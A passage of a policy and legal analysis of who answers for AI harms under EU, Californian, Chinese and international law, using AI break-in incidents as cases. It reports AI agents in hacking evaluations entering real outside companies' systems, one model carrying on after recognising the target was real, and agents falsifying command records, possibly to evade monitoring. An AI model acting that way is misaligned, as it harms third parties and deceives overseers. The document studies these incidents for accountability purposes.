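A deployer breaches the ban only by using the system *for the purpose* of producing the material. Accidental generation does not count.

This wording resolves several difficulties with applying a red line to weights or systems. "Reproducible" means that one freak image is probably not enough, although the law sets no minimum rate. "Without significant technical modification" limits what testers may add. A provider can also cite a filter in its defence, so the test covers the whole system, although training and capabilities are part of the evidence. According to the recitals, which explain how to read the law, the ban should not stop anyone from developing the technical capability.

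Whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on how the provider releases the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own website can watch for misuse and correct it. The recitals mention open-source release as a reason to expect different corrective measures, since the provider has much less control afterwards. This is realistic, but the systems that are hardest to correct may then carry a lighter duty of correction.

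### Who becomes the provider after a modification

The Act has one test for modified systems and another for modified models. Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to select job applicants. Under the consolidated text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply technical documentation, warn of known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out a high-risk use.

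Responsibility therefore passes to whoever made the change, but the original provider still has some of the evidence. The provider's duty to share it is useful because a company that adds tools to somebody else's system may not know how that system fails. However, the Omnibus postponed the section containing Article 25 until December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

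Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself does not settle who must comply when a model is modified. The European Commission filled this gap with guidelines in July 2025. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ to become the provider. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

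Few companies that fine-tune a large model use close to a third of its original training compute. The guideline makes it clear whether they count as providers, but it doesn't account for how fine-tuning changes the model's behavior. A company that repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning on a large public model would not become the provider of the resulting model.

A distilled model (the student) is trained on the answers of another model (the source), and is usually a new model with its own provider. The EU AI Act counts the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, so the computing power used to generate the source's answers should count towards the student's total, but the power used to train the source does not. A student trained with 10²⁴ operations would be above the guidelines' usual level for a general-purpose model, 10²³, but below the Act's threshold for presuming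 systemic risk, 10²⁵, even if its source was well above that threshold.

The Omnibus also has a rule that resembles the missile treaties' counting by type, but it benefits the company. If a provider lawfully supplies one unit of a high-risk system before the postponed duties begin, it may keep supplying units of the same type without meeting those duties, unless it significantly changes the design. According to *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices*, the two new bans have no such exemption and cover systems that were already on the market.

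### Who enforces the EU rules

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its API or source code, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Recalling a model whose weights have been published would still leave other people's copies in use.

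The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also now supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under its new powers, its officials can inspect offices, order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and order it to preserve data. An order to preserve data could protect evidence such as old system prompts.

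Breaches of Article 5 carry the heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

This division of work can leave two regulators responsible for a single incident. The AI Office would supervise both the model and the agent if OpenAI sold an agent built on its own model. But if the bookkeeping firm sold an agent built on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the Commission would supervise the model. Each could conclude that the part supervised by the other had caused the break-in.

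### California's largest developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies according to the models they train. Its text, which a database of AI laws reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains three nested definitions:

- A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
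- A **large frontier developer** also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California's statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy", and the EU defines an AI *system* in nearly the same words. California's threshold, set in computing operations, still ties its definition to training. But a treaty that took "model" from California's law and "system" from the EU's would give the two terms almost the same meaning.

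The operations counted toward the frontier-model threshold include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵ has therefore made a frontier model, even though neither stage alone passes the threshold.

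The result is less clear when a second company does the later training. Glassman, a lawyer, writes in *California's SB 53* that the law covers large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. The law's definition of a frontier developer seems narrower, because it depends on how much computing power "the person has used". An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this case. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

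The three tests produce different results when a second company continues training an open model. The table is for a model whose original training cost more than $100 million, which SB 1047 also required, and it uses the narrower reading of SB 53.

| Original training | Further training | New provider under EU guideline? | New covered model under SB 1047? | New frontier developer under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
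| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | No | No | No |
| 9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | No | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it appears to be a frontier model. But neither company used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so the law would have nobody to regulate.

### What SB 53 requires and punishes

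A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The framework has to cover internal use as well as public releases. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any **critical safety incident** within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

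- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

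SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. These behaviors resemble those on the Global Call's list of red lines, but SB 53 mainly requires developers to prepare for them and report them, and does not forbid the model to show them.

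The statute also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. An adjudicator would only have to decide whether the model's contribution was material, without assigning percentages to the weights and the scaffold. If a model merely started a ready-made password cracker, its developer would have a good argument that the model's contribution was not material.

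The definition of an incident is narrow. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify by itself, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. The agents' falsified command records might fall under the clause on deception, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. Someone would still have to show that the agents were trying to evade OpenAI's monitoring and that this indicated a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the incident qualified, a report would have been due by about 4 August, because OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July. The public might never see the report, because the law exempts it from disclosure, but the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

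Only large frontier developers face the civil penalties. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if one of them fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement the law forbids, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not mention them. A company that promises in its framework never to enter other people's computers could therefore face a penalty if it did, while a competitor that made no such promise would not.

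New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally treated a model distilled from a frontier model as another frontier model if the computing cost of distillation exceeded $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act closer to SB 53, which has no clause on distillation, so the final law may differ from the original on this point.

### China's service providers

China's rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies that already regulated online services and their content. For that purpose, it makes sense to regulate the company that offers a service to the public, because it has the user accounts and can block content or shut the service down. The company that trained the model may be abroad or may never deal with the public.

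China's algorithm rules, which took effect in March 2022, apply to services that use algorithms to recommend, rank or generate content. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must file details within ten working days of launch. The filing names the provider and describes the service, its field of use and the type of algorithm. It includes the provider's own assessment of the algorithm's safety but not a copy of the weights.

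The deep synthesis measures, in force since January 2023, cover synthetic text, images, audio and video. They extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology to the service provider. This is the clearest case in which the Chinese rules cover a company other than the service provider, but they still regulate that company for what it supplies.

China's generative AI measures of August 2023 apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A provider whose service can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The AlienChat developers had skipped these steps.

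Chinese authorities regulate the service, but a change to the model's weights can affect whether that service needs a filing or only a simpler registration. A company that offers its own generative model to the public files the service, while an app that directly calls a model already on file can register instead. A company that fine-tunes an open model has changed the weights, so it would probably need its own filing.

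The security assessment contains something close to a limit on the failure rate. A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to test their services on a sample of at least 1,000 questions and requires at least 90% of the answers to be acceptable. A service could therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be reasonable for screening content before launch, but it would be far too loose for a rule against break-ins.

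If a provider finds illegal content after launch, it must stop generating it, remove it, report it and correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. A duty on the service provider can therefore lead to a change in the model's weights. A company that only calls another firm's model cannot change the weights and would have to add a filter or switch models.

The rules on human-like interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, follow the same pattern. The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally, and placed the duties on the provider. It called for a security assessment at launch and another when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules would cover a companion app but not a bookkeeping tool that used the same weights.

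### One break-in under three sets of rules

Suppose the bookkeeping firm fine-tunes an open model on old invoices, gives it a browser and a command line, and sells the agent to small businesses. The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the fine-tuning took 10²². A customer asks the agent to recover a missing invoice, and it guesses a supplier's password and logs in.

**In the EU**, the firm is the provider of the agent and the customer is its deployer. Article 5 doesn't ban computer intrusion, so it doesn't apply, and recovering invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm isn't the model's provider, because it used only a thousandth of the computing power that would have made it one. A national authority could still order the firm to correct or withdraw the agent, but would have to show that the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights,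 perhaps by exposing personal data.

The model is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the Commission could investigate whether its developer had assessed and reduced the risk of cyberattacks. The Commission would have to show that the developer had done this inadequately, and one guessed password would be weak evidence of that. The customer would probably not be held responsible under the AI Act.

**In California**, SB 53 covers nobody in this case, because the model's training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the original training had taken 2 × 10²⁶, its developer would be a frontier developer, but on the narrower reading the firm still would not be. The break-in would not be a critical safety incident unless it involved the deaths, injuries, vast damage or deception that the law requires. The Attorney General could act only if the original developer was large and had breached one of its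 duties, such as keeping a promise in its own framework.

**In China**, the firm is the service provider if it offers the agent to the public there. The authorities could act if it had skipped a required assessment or filing. To prove this, they would need only the firm's records and evidence that the service was available. This would be the easiest of the three cases to prove, but the violation would have little to do with the password. If the firm had used the agent only on its own accounts, the generative AI measures would not apply. The rules would not cover the original developer unless it also offered a service in China or supplied technology that the deep synthesis measures cover.

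In all three places, the supplier would do better to start with ordinary computer crime law, which forbids the entry itself but generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally. The firm and the customer could both answer that they never meant the agent to guess a password.

A clause modeled on the EU's new image bans could close this gap. It would forbid supplying a system without adequate safeguards if unauthorized entry is a reasonably foreseeable outcome that can be reproduced without significant technical modification. Investigators would rerun the firm's agent on similar tasks and check what stops it at a login page. If the agent repeatedly guessed passwords and nothing stopped it, the firm would be in breach even though it intended no break-in.

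Such a clause would probably not cover the original developer, since it supplied weights rather than a system, and the firm modified them and added the tools. That seems fair if the original model behaves well with ordinary tools. It would be a serious omission if every agent built on those weights also crossed the red line, and covering that case would require a separate clause on models.

| Rule | Unit | Addressee | Trigger | Remedy |
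|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | AI system | Provider or deployer | Supplying or using a forbidden kind of system | Withdrawal; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Model | Its provider, or a modifier that used over a third of the original computing power | Failure to document the model or, above the risk threshold, to assess and reduce risks | Changes, restriction or recall; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
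| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | AI system | Provider, or whoever rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes it | Failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems | Correction or withdrawal; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Frontier developer; penalties only for large ones | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or breach of the company's own framework | Civil penalty up to $1 million per violation |
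| China, algorithm and AI service rules | Service offered to the public | Service provider; sometimes its technical supporter | Missing assessment or filing, or illegal content | Correction, further training or suspension; penalties under other laws |

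## Which company answers when several took part?

Several companies may have contributed to the bookkeeping firm's break-in. One trained the model, another distributed it, the firm wrote the instruction and a host ran the agent. The EU, Californian and Chinese rules each specify in advance who must comply, but they leave out some of these companies. Some American scholars would regulate the largest developers as organizations instead of regulating their models one at a time.

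### The case for the company as the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law on the most advanced AI should apply to companies based on traits of the company, such as how much it spends on research. Models make a poor target because they change too fast. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly. If an adjudicator took three months to rule on a model, the developer would have changed its weights about a dozen times by then.

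Thresholds based on training compute also go out of date. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many larger ones at programming. They also doubt that regulators can count training compute unambiguously. For example, if a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, somebody has to decide whether to count the repeated work twice.

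Their other main argument is that much of the risk depends on a developer's decisions rather than on any model's properties. A developer may fail to vet new employees, let a foreign government steal a training method or quietly abolish an internal safety check. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument because it followed a warning that OpenAI's staff did not consider serious enough to stop a test.

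Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. The comparison works well for a model that runs on its developer's own computers, but published weights are more like the drug.

Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to in the current one. Such a company might have to regularly disclose any dangerous abilities or tendencies it has found in its models. Nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, a question that caused major problems for the presumption about model families.

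Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating companies would still raise many of the same problems as regulating models, such as how to detect a dangerous behavior. Regulators would therefore still need evidence about what a company's AI did, even when the rule names the company.

### What a rule for large companies misses

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by splitting itself up. If a group spent $1.5 billion equally through two subsidiaries, neither would reach a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking law. They add that the split would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

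Open weights are a harder problem because a rule for large developers can cover the decision to publish a model, but not what thousands of smaller firms do with it afterwards. Ball acknowledges this and calls the solution unclear. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, Ball and Ramakrishnan think that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer for the rest, apart from investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure.

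The approach also depends on frontier development staying expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could identify the companies to watch because training ever larger models required scarce computing power and energy. If a cheaper method produced comparable models, the $1 billion threshold might not cover the company that found it.

Another objection is that heavy rules protect the companies that can afford to comply. A high threshold would avoid much of this problem, because small firms would have no new duties. The objection applies more strongly to Ball's own proposal, under which developers could choose to have a private, government-authorized body certify their safety practices. In return, they would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for damages) over their customers' misuse. A large developer can probably buy that protection more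 easily than a small one. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, which might help smaller developers.

It would also leave the supplier with fewer companies to sue. If the model's developer had a certificate and the bookkeeping firm's reckless instruction counted as misuse, the supplier could recover its losses only from the firm, which may have little money.

According to Lawfare, the US executive branch was considering a stricter version in 2026, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it. The article recommends careful design in response, with a government agency supervising the organization and a right of appeal to that agency and then to the federal courts.

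### Three ways to choose among companies

None of these proposals includes a rule for dividing responsibility for a single break-in. An adjudicator could ask who controlled the choice that led to it, who could have prevented it most easily, or who profited from the activity.

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, assigns responsibility according to the decisions each party could make. A developer controls training, testing and release. Whoever builds the product controls its tools and permissions, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert uses Drupal as an example. If somebody runs a fraudulent website on it, the site's owner is responsible for the fraud, but the Drupal project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws in its code.

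Under this test, the bookkeeping firm is responsible for the instruction and the command line. The developer is responsible for releasing the model without adequate testing, if it did so. Buytaert strongly favors open weights, and the test suits that position because it moves much of the responsibility to the people who download them. But he accepts that publication cannot be undone, so the decision to publish could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control.

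Economists who study law often ask who could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose the firm could have prevented the break-in by requiring an employee to approve every login, at a cost of $500, or the developer could have prevented it by training the model further, at a cost of $2 million. For this one break-in, the firm's precaution is cheaper. But the developer's is cheaper if more than 4,000 firms run agents with the same fault. With 10,000 firms, for example, the firms' precautions would cost $5 million in total. An adjudicator therefore has to decide whether to compare costs for one break-in or for the whole market.

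This calculation assumes that both precautions work equally well, which nobody would know without testing them. The companies also have most of the cost figures, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its own costs.

One test assigns responsibility to the company that **profits**, on the principle that whoever earns money from a risky activity should also bear its losses. The test is easy to apply when one company collects all the revenue. It works poorly for open models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the firm that uses them.

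| Test | What the accuser must prove | Does it matter what the company knew? | Do its precautions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Who made the relevant choice, or could have changed it | Mostly for the size of the penalty | Yes, if it had control and did not use it |
| Cheapest precaution | What each precaution would have cost and prevented | Yes, because nobody pays to prevent a danger they could not foresee | Yes, this is the main issue |
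| Profit | Who earned what from the activity | No | No |

The three tests can point to different companies, and disputes over which one is responsible were central to a series of cases in the summer of 2026.

### The tests run by Irregular

AI developers hire Irregular, a security startup, to measure their models' hacking ability before release. In 2026, models from several of its customers entered outside companies' systems during these tests, which were supposed to run on simulated networks.

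Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, is the most detailed account. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations, the earliest in April. The accounts that Anthropic and Irregular have published make it possible to say who was responsible for most of the setup:

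| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The model's training | Anthropic |
| Running it without the usual filters and monitoring | Anthropic |
| The prompt, which said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search | Anthropic |
| The simulated network, which was in fact connected to the internet | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic |
| The fictional target's name, which matched a real domain | Irregular |
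| Checking the logs | Both could have done more |

The row about the network leaves unclear whether somebody at Irregular switched on internet access for a reason and failed to tell Anthropic, or made a mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional, but also explains that some tests need controlled access to be realistic. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says neither knew that the network was open. An adjudicator would want to see the messages the companies exchanged before the test.

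Their accounts of the instructions also differ in emphasis. Irregular points out that the model had the target's address on the simulated network and that nobody told it to go anywhere else, while Anthropic admits that nobody told it to stay on that network. Both statements can be true, but they suggest that different parties were at fault.

The developers assigned fault differently. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, but said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta, whose model entered one outside company's system, told the BBC that the cause was a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's test and that it was still gathering details, according to Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system*.

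Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, as saying the company had worked with its "training partner" on the partner's changes to its testing. Google reportedly did not consider the behavior misalignment, because Gemini had stopped in all three cases. In these statements, neither Meta nor Google identified a mistake of its own.

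Irregular acknowledged that it had failed to notice that the fictional name it chose matched a real domain. It also wrote that the domain's owner did not follow several common security practices, which made the domain easy for most frontier models to enter. It therefore considered the incident weak evidence about any particular model.

That argument is more persuasive about the models' skill than about their conduct. Several developers' models went astray in the same environment, which does suggest that the environment contributed. But according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on anyway, whereas a newer research model stopped. Irregular didn't train either model, so Anthropic has to answer for that difference.

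### Applying the tests

Under the control test, Irregular and Anthropic share responsibility, because Irregular controlled the network and the name, while Anthropic controlled the prompt, the model and the filters that were missing. The test would be easier to apply to the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July, where, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes, the evaluator had given the model internet access on purpose.

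The simplest precaution was probably to block internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since done this for all the models it tests, for every customer. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures". Blocking access does make the tests less realistic. Careful checks also take time, and Irregular says it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If its customers insist on that pace, they bear some responsibility for what Irregular misses.

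Anthropic could also have taken simple precautions. It thinks Claude would probably not have used the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. Reading the transcripts earlier would have helped too, at least to stop the incidents from recurring. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and had found all three incidents by the next day. It did not know what had happened before then, but it had held some of the transcripts since April and could have found out quickly.

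For a red line, it would be a mistake to add the victims to the list, because a weak password does not give anyone permission to break in. An economist might include them anyway, since a stronger password may be the cheapest precaution.

The profit test would count both the fee Irregular earned and the information the developers gained, which helped them bring a product to market. The developers presumably had more to gain. But the test would excuse the AI Security Institute, a public body that sells nothing, even though its agents acted against real people and organizations. Profit is a sensible basis for deciding who compensates a victim when several companies are at fault, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone crossed a red line.

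Asking who had control and asking who could easily have prevented the harm both lead to at least two companies here. It would be unfair to make a victim work out each company's share of the liability, especially when the evidence is in the companies' private messages. A workable rule would let the victim recover its whole loss from either company, which could then claim part of it back from the other. Contracts can settle those shares in advance. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) advises businesses to ask how a model's developer and its evaluators have divided liability by contract, and who has promised to cover the other's losses. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and an adjudicator could also use those records.

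Responsibility for disclosure needs its own rule. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google was also affected, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular had told Google in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

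Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' statements out of respect for their processes. That is understandable for a contractor, but it means the company with the best view of the whole problem waited for the others. An adjudicator would do better to require the evaluator and the developer to each report what they know.

Irregular also argues that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. The Record notes that its report gave no total. A shared cause is a good reason to treat the misconfiguration as one mistake, but under a single-event rule each computer the models entered would still be a separate breach.

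### A chatbot's promise in Hangzhou

So far, the choice among companies has depended mostly on which one was careless. An adjudicator could instead apply **strict liability**, which would make a company liable for whatever its AI does, even if the company was careful. Many countries apply strict liability to defective products, but a Chinese court rejected it for a chatbot in January 2026.

Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG describes a case that began in June 2025, when a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did so and lost. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as the company's agent. It also classified generative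 AI as a service, not a product, so strict product liability did not apply. The user therefore had to prove that the company's conduct was at fault, and a wrong answer was not enough. Neither side appealed.

The company had both developed and operated the chatbot, so the court did not have to choose between companies. Its reasoning would still matter if two companies were involved. Under strict liability, a victim in the Irregular cases would have to prove only that a company's model entered the victim's system. Under the Hangzhou approach, the victim would also have to prove what the company failed to do, and a company with good records of its precautions might avoid liability.

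The ruling does not necessarily extend to break-ins. Liang describes Chinese courts as strict on illegal content and pragmatic on accuracy, and a break-in is more like illegal content than like an inaccuracy. In the "Ultraman" case, a court held a platform liable after users uploaded pictures of the Japanese superhero to train models that produced lookalikes. Liang concludes that courts expect more of a company the more control it has and the more it gains commercially, which combines two of the three tests.

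For a red line, it seems best to decide whether a breach occurred separately from who was at fault. Because the prohibition has no exceptions, unauthorized entry would be a breach even if nobody was careless. Fault would then affect which company pays the penalty and how much. If a breach required fault, every developer and evaluator could produce evidence of reasonable care, and the adjudicator might have to conclude that a forbidden break-in did not breach the red line.

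### What the voluntary agreements say

The companies' promises do little to settle which company answers for another's actions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed it, but Irregular did not. Internal controls could include checks on contractors, though a company's promise about its own organization does not by itself make the company answerable for a contractor's mistake.

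The Paris text of November 2026 comes closer, because it mentions accountability according to each actor's role. Libnanews (2026) reports that the developers agreed to share information about known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and that the signatories supported a "clarification of responsibilities". This implies that responsibilities are not yet clear. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The signatories also support more independent evaluations, which would put more unreleased models on networks that someone other than the developer has configured.

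## Which state answers when the activity crosses borders?

A treaty on AI red lines would bind states, but the companies behind a single break-in can be based in several of them. The supplier can sue the bookkeeping firm. If the supplier's government wants to complain to another government instead, it has to decide which one and show why that state should answer for what a private company did.

Under general international law, a state harmed by a break-in from abroad can argue that the break-in was another state's own act, or that the other state wrongly failed to prevent it. The treaties on outer space instead make certain states pay for damage on the ground whether or not they did anything wrong. That rule does not apply to AI, but a red-line treaty could adopt a similar one.

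### When private conduct becomes an act of the state

The International Law Commission (2001), a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects, wrote the standard rules on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. A state commits a wrongful act if some conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A red-line treaty would supply the obligation, and four of the Commission's articles do most of the work on attribution:

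- **Article 4** covers the state's organs, such as ministries, armies and courts. Whatever they do officially is an act of the state.
- **Article 5** covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, for instance a private company that runs a prison. It applies only while they act in that capacity.
- **Article 8** covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
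- **Article 11** covers conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its government endorsed the students who had seized the US embassy and kept the hostages.

Articles 5 and 8 refer to persons or entities, and an AI agent is probably neither, so an adjudicator would look at whoever deployed it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that attribution is then easy when a state organ fields the system, because Article 4 applies regardless of what carried out the individual action. Autonomy complicates the separate question of individuals' responsibility.

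*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about military cyber commands. A commander may authorize an autonomous attack well before it happens and later deny knowing what the system would do. The state can't use that excuse, because the command's conduct counts as the state's own. But the paper points out that a state can keep all the records international law requires without showing any to its parliament or the public.

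Under Article 7, a state is also responsible for its organs when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so the UK could hardly excuse the institute's July incident by saying that the agents had gone beyond their task. A foreign government would still have to show that the actions breached an obligation the UK owed to it.

Article 7 does not extend to private people who act under Article 8. If a ministry asks a contractor to find out a foreign supplier's prices, and the contractor's AI agent breaks into the supplier's server to get them, the ministry can say it never asked for a break-in. Vague instructions are normal with AI agents, so states could raise this defense often.

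### How much control is enough

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set the usual test for control in 1986. Nicaragua wanted the United States to answer for crimes committed by the contras, rebels it supported. The United States had financed, organized and equipped them, selected targets and planned their operation as a whole. The Court held that this did not make the United States responsible for the crimes, because responsibility required **effective control** over the particular operations in which they took place.

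The Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras. Similarly, a government that pays a hacking group may be responsible for the payment even if nobody can attribute the hacking to it.

A UN criminal tribunal used a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It required only **overall control** of an armed group, which meant helping to plan and supervise its military operations as well as financing and equipping it. The ICJ declined to use this test in its 2007 ruling on the Srebrenica genocide. Cassese (2007), who had been a judge in the Tadić appeal, explains in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* that the Court applied effective control and did not attribute the killings by Bosnian Serb forces to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (later Serbia).

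The Commission's commentary notes that the tribunal was deciding a different legal question, and then says that control has to be judged case by case. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* says the commentary also adopts the stricter test, which overstates its position. Since 2007, though, a government that relies on overall control has had to argue against the ICJ's judgment.

Suppose an intelligence service pays a private company to run hacking agents and tells it which industries to target, but lets the company choose the servers. The service probably would not have effective control over any one break-in. It might have overall control, although the tribunal was thinking of organized armed groups, not software firms. If an intelligence officer wrote a prompt ordering the agent into a named server, the company would have acted on the state's instructions, so the choice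 of test would hardly matter. To prove this, the victim's government would need the prompt, and the company or its host probably has the only copy.

A state can also be responsible under Article 16 for helping another state commit a wrongful act. The helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be wrongful if the helper did it. According to the commentary, cases about human rights abuses also require examining whether the state intended its aid to facilitate them. A government that knowingly kept a state-owned data center running for another government's illegal attack could meet these conditions, but one that had only allowed a company to publish the model years earlier would not. Article 16 does not cover help to private companies, so it applies only if another state committed the main breach.

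### The duty to prevent harm from one's territory

A state can be responsible for failing to stop private conduct that it did not control. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In 1949, the ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the channel closely, and held it responsible for not warning the ships. The Court stated a general principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

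The Court also said in its judgment that control over territory does not in itself show what a government knew. But a victim state may rely more freely on inference, because it can't easily collect evidence inside another country. A state harmed by an AI system would need to rely on inference too, since the logs are usually abroad.

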